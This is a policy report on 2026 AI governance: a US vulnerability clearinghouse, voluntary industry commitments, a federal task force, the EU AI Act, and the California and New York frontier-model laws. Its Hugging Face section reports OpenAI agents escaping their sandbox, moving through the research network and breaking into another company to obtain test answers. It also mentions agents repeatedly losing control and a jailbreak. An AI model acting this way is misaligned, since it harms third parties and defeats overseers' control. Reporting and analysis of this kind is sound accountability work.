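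The clearinghouse is meant to handle the large volume of vulnerability reports that AI models generate. When thousands of people scan the same code with these models, many report the same flaw and some report flaws that don't exist. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have to read all of these reports. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, said a clearinghouse that checked reports, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes her alongside several experts who doubt that it will be.

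The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA, its parent the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of War. The national cyber director and the head of the NSA also have a role under the order, according to the law firm Steptoe. The private members are harder to identify because the White House credits "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" without naming them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* points out. A senior official said the clearinghouse would use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Mythos 5 was still under export controls two weeks earlier.

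The choice of the Treasury puzzled many specialists. The department has some claim to the role because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but it has little experience of coordinating repairs. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this job to CISA before the administration hollowed out the agency, and that it would be better to rehire CISA's staff. He also thinks the private sector is doing well without the government. He is not a neutral judge of that, since Corridor sells security for AI-written code, but his point about CISA doesn't depend on it.

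### One report, from discovery to patch

Suppose a regional bank uses an AI model to scan the open-source library that handles its customers' logins, and the model finds a way to get in without a password. This hypothetical example follows the steps that officials and CISA's partners have described.

The bank could tell the library's maintainers directly, as most people who find flaws probably will. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects people to turn to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. This flaw might need it, because hundreds of other banks use the same library.

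Gold Eagle's software first looks for duplicates of a report and helps check that the report is sound. If the flaw qualifies for coordinated disclosure, meaning a private warning to the software's maker before anyone publishes the flaw, a case opens in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Finders, software makers and coordinators use this online platform to work on a flaw together. White House officials presented VINCE as new, according to CyberScoop, but K&L Gates notes that CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has run it since 2020.

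The bank's report should then follow CISA's usual procedure, which the Open Charge Alliance presentation *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) outlines. An analyst searches public lists and old cases for the same flaw, puts the bank in touch with the maintainers, and asks the maintainers to confirm that the flaw is real. A laboratory can assess how much damage an attacker could do with it.

CERT/CC and CISA then rank vulnerabilities with a decision tree instead of a numerical score, the same method used to set federal agencies' patching deadlines. The login flaw would rank near the top because anyone online can reach the login page and an attacker could automate the break-in. Unlike a federal agency, a bank that uses the library would have no deadline under CISA's directive.

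The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that a team of industry and government engineers would help write patches. In July the administrators were still building a system to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking them. Any delay gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

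The bank's report is most likely to be delayed while it waits for an analyst. Moussouris said that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. According to the White House release, Gold Eagle uses the government's existing resources. Automatic sorting helps with the first stage of handling reports, but a maintainer still has to write a fix and make sure it doesn't lock the bank's customers out.

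No public figures show how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were genuine or how many led to a patch. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Without a baseline, Gold Eagle's response time is under 98 days if receiving a report counts as a practical effect, but unknown if only a repaired system counts.

### Legal protection for sharing flaws

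A company that reports a flaw in its own product creates written proof that it knew. A customer or regulator could later use that proof against it, particularly if no fix exists yet. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect them, which could make them hesitate.

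The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under certain conditions, it shields companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, exempts that information from public-records requests, and lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law. K&L Gates warns that companies don't automatically meet these conditions. For example, submitting information to a university-run platform might not count as sharing it with the federal government.

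The act could also expire soon after the launch. It had lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it in short extensions, the latest of which ran to 30 September 2026, 78 days after the launch. A company deciding in August whether to report a difficult flaw could not be sure that the act would still protect it by the time the flaw was fixed. A senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggested that the government could write some protections into contracts with participants instead.

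Independent researchers have less protection than companies. They depend on a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging people under the federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits, and any administration can change it. Executive Order 14409 also makes enforcing the same law a priority. A cautious researcher might therefore prefer to report anonymously, which VINCE allows in some cases.

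### A store of unrepaired flaws

Vulnerability reports have to be stored until the patches are ready. Moussouris called the central store a "bug jackpot" for hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects.

The number of unrepaired flaws an intruder could steal from the store depends on how quickly reports arrive and how long repairs take. If 100 genuine reports arrived each day and every repair took 30 days, the store would hold about 3,000 unrepaired flaws at any time. Cutting repairs to ten days would reduce that to about 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the relationship holds for any steady flow of reports, so paying for more analysts to speed up repairs would make both the store and the software safer.

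Industry has started several similar projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. Spreading reports among them would limit what a thief could steal from any one project, but it would also bring back the duplicates that Gold Eagle is meant to remove. The projects could find those duplicates by sharing reports with each other, but that would create more copies to steal.

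Besides hackers, the NSA is a concern because it could find an unrepaired flaw very useful for spying. The agency is part of the Department of War, which sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that includes CERT/CC, and K&L Gates says institutes of this kind owe their sponsors full disclosure of their affairs. There is no public evidence that the NSA has taken flaws from VINCE for spying. Still, a published rule on what the agency may see, and whether it may delay a repair, would give a nervous company more reason to report.

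Trust in the Treasury's own security weakened in November, when its financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, disconnected some systems after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). Nothing links the incident to Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon, not the Treasury, operates VINCE. But the White House was also reorganising its cyber operations after a leadership shake-up (Federal News Network, 2026, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*), which makes it an awkward time to ask companies to share their most dangerous secrets.

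### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security had earlier tried an advisory board, announcing the 22-member AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models.

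In November 2024, about seven months later, the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the board. The framework recommended separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments when power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure use AI.

The board lasted about nine months, which was too short to find out whether anyone did. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including this board. CAISI's testing agreements survived the change of government.

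### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump preferred promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026 chief executives met the president at the White House and signed what CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes as voluntary safety standards. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which December reports list as SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the document in four points. On 3 December, 65 days after signing, the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out.

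| Commitment | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | Standards by the end of January 2027 |
| Give oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into systems | Internal safety team by 31 December 2026 |
| Have outsiders assess the controls | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Have an independent board-level committee review progress | Committee in place by 31 January 2027 |

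These points deal mostly with models that act harmfully on their own. The push for them came after an OpenAI model, acting autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Monitoring a model's abilities would also help against misuse, since a developer needs to know what a criminal could do with the model. But the four points, as reported, don't require companies to check their customers, share information about attackers or report jailbreaks. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" people who use the models for harm.

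The White House announced no way to enforce the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue businesses for deceiving consumers, might in principle act against a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it. But Duball noted that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies. It would also be hard to prove that a company had broken such a general promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

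Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start". In July 2023 seven American companies had given the Biden administration voluntary commitments that explicitly covered frontier models (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Four of the seven also signed the 2026 accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the earlier commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. Congress was still at an impasse three years later, so the accord served as a second stopgap.

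The December deadlines make the new accord easier to check than the old one, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the scope of the audit is unsettled, because the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor still have no full definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who examines very little.

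### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials who agreed those dates with the companies lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

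Stopping criminals from using AI is only a small part of the federal task force's mandate. Trump wants it to coordinate federal policy, keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans, and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

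The full task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, 11 days after the announcement, and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting also set up protocols and committees (Reuters, 2026, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The president's science advisers are to write a report on the risks in three areas. Two bear directly on misuse: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and biosecurity and other dual-use applications. The third is control of the models.

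*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that no new laws or rules came up. But the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was a malfunction in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

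The most useful plan for countering misuse is a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A shared warning might reach a second company before an attacker banned by the first does. But Michael, who is in charge of building the system, wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's exclusion from defence work, and in June a jailbreak report led to the export-control order within about a day. Both episodes give developers a reason to describe a jailbreak as minor, or to delay reporting it until they have a fix.

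The United States got around this problem in aviation by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports from pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could send reports to CAISI or CERT/CC and specify in advance which reports could lead to an order. The task force has not announced any such protection.

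Its main public result by early December was the set of dates for the Joint Commitment. It was then on day 51 of its 120 days, so the lack of a policy was not yet a failure.

### What companies bring, and who is missing

The first argument for working through such bodies is that companies and software maintainers know things the government does not. Only OpenAI can see what its customers ask its models to do, for example, and only a library's maintainers know whether a patch will break something else. A government that wrote rules without their help would make avoidable mistakes. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, argues that shared information could also help small towns and utilities that cannot look for flaws themselves.

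Speed is the other attraction, but the record is mixed. Officials can call a meeting within days because they need no new statute, but the Joint Commitment had no deadlines for more than two months. Gold Eagle got further in 42 days. It had staff who knew how to handle reports, a director at each agency under orders to cooperate, and VINCE.

Companies that supply the knowledge also gain influence over the result. Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to oversee, and the Joint Commitment does little to prevent it. The signatories write their own control standards, then choose and presumably pay the auditors who check them. An auditor who wants to keep the client may be lenient. American accounting had this weakness before the Enron scandal, after which Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. No equivalent body inspects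 AI auditors. Publishing each auditor's name, access and findings would be an inexpensive partial substitute.

The government also has power over the companies it called to the White House, and it had already acted against Anthropic twice that year. An informal body can let officials press for concessions without a reviewable order, as they did with GPT-5.6. Capture and coercion can occur together if large developers accept officials' private demands in return for rules that suit them.

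The accord could harm smaller firms, which have no say in it. None of the six signatories is a start-up, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai are outside the accord too. If federal buyers or insurers begin to expect the accord's controls, a company with 30 employees would have to pay for an auditor and a board committee under terms that Google and Meta helped to shape. For now, small firms avoid that expense, but the accord does not cover their models.

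The highest-level bodies are the least accountable. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders are all federal officials. If its other members are too, the force is not covered by the 1972 law that requires many advisory committees to open their meetings and balance their membership. Gold Eagle's private partners are anonymous, as are the trusted partners under the same order, so outsiders cannot tell who hears about flaws first. Members of Congress can question the officials who run these bodies, but companies have no published way to appeal how Gold Eagle ranks their flaws.

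Such bodies are also easy to close, as the 2024 board was. Another president could quickly drop the task force and the Joint Commitment. By contrast, CERT/CC, which does the slow work behind Gold Eagle, has coordinated repairs since 1988.

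## Laws passed in advance in the European Union, California and New York

CERT/CC could start on Gold Eagle's reports at once because it had been doing similar work for decades. Similarly, a law may take years to pass, but officials can then use it as soon as something goes wrong. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models, and events in 2026 tested the European and Californian ones.

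### From proposal to enforcement in Europe

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. It barely dealt with general-purpose models, since ChatGPT's release was still 19 months away. The European Parliament and the member governments added rules for these models while negotiating the final text, which they agreed on in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

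Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That was 1,929 days after the Commission proposed the Act.

Later amendments did not change this date. A package called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. While the package was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the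 powers over general-purpose models. Under an older grace period, models already on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply, though few of them will be among the most advanced by then.

### How the Commission can restrict a model

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

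The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal talks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such talks its "first tool of choice" and says they would continue or intensify after August 2026. If talks are not enough, the Commission has formal powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act.

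Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn the developer about fines for false or incomplete answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's answers leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer must provide access, which can include source code, whereas CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

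Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that the developer meet its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's law firm summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

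The Commission must give the developer its reasons for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and let the developer answer them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

An ordinary restriction would therefore take at least two weeks, and probably months if the AI Office evaluated the model first. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a risk, but does not clearly require one before it restricts a model. In an urgent case, the Commission could in principle withdraw a model within days, much as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5. It would have to defend that choice in court, where the developer could argue that a milder measure would have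 worked.

A recall suits closed models best, since the Commission could not retrieve copies of published weights.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers have signed, but Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

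| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, not from the incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

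California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is described in Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* as the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after the legislature had softened it under industry pressure, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

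Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act into law in December 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
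| Deadline for a first report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can that office stop a model? | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
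| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's equivalent duties had not yet begun in December 2026.

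The Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. It can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it cannot order the developer to fix anything, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The public does not see the reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

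### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
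- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

Most malicious use would fall outside this list. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 broke into several organisations, but nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic would probably not have to report a similar attack to California today. The jailbreak of Fable 5 that alarmed the US government in June 2026 would not qualify either, because it had not led to any known harm.

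Under the broader Code of Practice, a similar espionage campaign would arguably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have five days to send its first report. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 campaign, so a first report would have reached the AI Office while the attackers were still active. The report would be incomplete, but it could help officials warn other companies before the attackers switched to those companies' models.

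### The Commission's response to Mythos and later models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 117 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Until then, the AI Office could talk to Anthropic but could not fine it or compel it to provide access. It was also uncertain how much of the Act applied to the model, because Anthropic had not released it to the public and the Act's main duties concern models that developers place on the EU market.

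The Commission first formally used its powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained them. Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent developers of general-purpose models documents titled "Simple request for information". The requests seem to have been more a first check on compliance across the industry than a reaction to Mythos. If Mythos did prompt them, the response took 139 days.

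On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into several organisations' systems that summer. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that, in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not discuss which versions of their models were available in the EU. By early December there was no public record of a formal evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

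Staffing may slow the Commission down more than procedure does. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its enforcement, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission would keep enforcing the rules.

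### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incident that prompted Regnier's warning involved no malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models' only intended route to the internet was a service that fetches software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, according to KQED. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems.

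Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a later lawsuit, which alleges that the trouble began weeks earlier. Agents reached the internet by 26 May and took full control of the package service on 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one small part of the system to administering several clusters of machines. According to the complaint, there were about 700 agents.

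Hugging Face discovered the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

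*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the intrusion as harm without malicious intent. The case is still a useful test of laws meant for misuse because, whether or not a criminal was behind the first attack, a hospital needs to know that a model can break into a well-run technology company.

KQED found that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because nobody was injured, the damage was not catastrophic and the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. The last reason is debatable. The law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would evade its monitoring. But even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic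 risk had materially increased. A developer with 15 days to decide whether to report could easily conclude that it did not have to.

The European rules worked little better. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. The Code's five-day deadline seems suitable for a case like this one, but it starts only when the developer knows about its model's role, and OpenAI says it did not know until Hugging Face told it.

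The AI Act also has a gap for unreleased models. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI said the models involved in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in development. The Act might therefore apply more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the model in development, though an intrusion into another company's systems is hard to call purely internal.

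### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits followed in California, both based mainly on older or more general laws than SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI broke the state's computer-crime law by causing its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST is asking for a court order against further intrusions but no damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

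LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would help less against a developer whose model a criminal had misused, since the developer could still argue that the criminal was responsible. British Columbia's lawsuit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge is closer to that kind of case. Bot Mutiny reports that the province accuses OpenAI of failing to warn police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

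California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Elsewhere, 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

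Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's admission. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that in one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

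If those 80 incidents happened as alleged, the reporting duty missed nearly all of the information that would have been most useful to the state. Bonta learned the number through an investigation, and even then only in part. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

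OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). This objection has some merit, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI resumed testing after seeing signs of trouble.

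Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could also count each misled customer, which would make the total much larger. The injunction he wants is likely to matter more, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models. No court had ruled on the injunction by early December, so neither suit had yet produced the kind of practical effect that would mark the end of the response time.

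### Making companies follow their own rules

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies even without an incident, so the state could enforce it before anyone is hurt. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking the law over a model release in February 2026. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

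The watchdog's accusation in September was easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, which does not cover loss of control, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking.

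If the tiers are missing, OpenAI seems to have broken a clear promise that SB 53 made binding. There is no public record of a penalty under the law. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, and the fines for three would total at most $3 million. Requiring developers to keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules but must then follow them.

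### Objections and replies

Critics say such laws go out of date before legislators finish debating them. The training thresholds are one example. Developers keep getting more ability from less computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations might one day match Mythos Preview. A small company could then publish that model's weights without being subject to most of the duties in California's SB 53.

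The EU can adapt its rules more easily than California because the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, or change the threshold, without a new act of the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. The definition of an incident needs changing sooner than the threshold does. A duty to report any unauthorised intrusion by a frontier model, whether or not a person directed it, would have covered both the Hugging Face incident and the 2025 espionage campaign.

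Another objection is that reports are of little use to an office that cannot stop a release. If a developer reported that its new model could shut down a power grid, California's Office of Emergency Services could warn others but could not delay the launch. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign. He also said the work was not finished. Newsom's veto of Wiener's earlier bill suggests Wiener was right about what was politically possible.

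A better argument for separating the two functions is that developers may report more openly to an office that cannot immediately take their product away, as pilots do to NASA. The attorney general can still ask a court to intervene, as Bonta did. But the separation works only if the office has people who understand the reports and can warn defenders in time. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much better suited to a cyberattack than California's 15 days, although New York also defines incidents narrowly, in terms of injury and catastrophe.

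OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants it to go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks the company may partly hope to create an obstacle for competitors. Larger developers can afford compliance more easily. SB 53's revenue threshold removes much of this concern because start-ups do not have to publish a framework, but lowering the threshold to cover small open-weight developers would bring the concern back.

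The conflict with federal policy is harder to resolve. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration argues that a company cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules for one model, and that differing state laws would slow American developers in their race with China.

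An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general had urged Congress not to block state AI laws. So far the patchwork of state laws is also smaller than its critics imply, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict, so a developer could report each incident once. Congress or a federal agency would first have to create that standard.

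## Fast response and durable rules compared

The quickest of the eight responses took effect within a day, and the slowest took more than four months. When a case involved several instruments, the table uses the one with the clearest first effect.

| Case | Trigger | Response time | Legal basis | Who was bound | Right of appeal | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on Grok | Sexualised images, from 25 December 2025 | 16–17 days | Existing rules on online services and content | X and xAI; local users lost access | Unclear; Malaysia heard X first | xAI restricted image editing, perhaps for other reasons |
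| Exclusion of Anthropic | Refusal of contract terms, 26 February | 1 day | None cited at first, then two supply-chain statutes | Agencies and defence contractors | Lawsuits in two courts, which disagreed | Agencies dropped Claude; no link to misuse |
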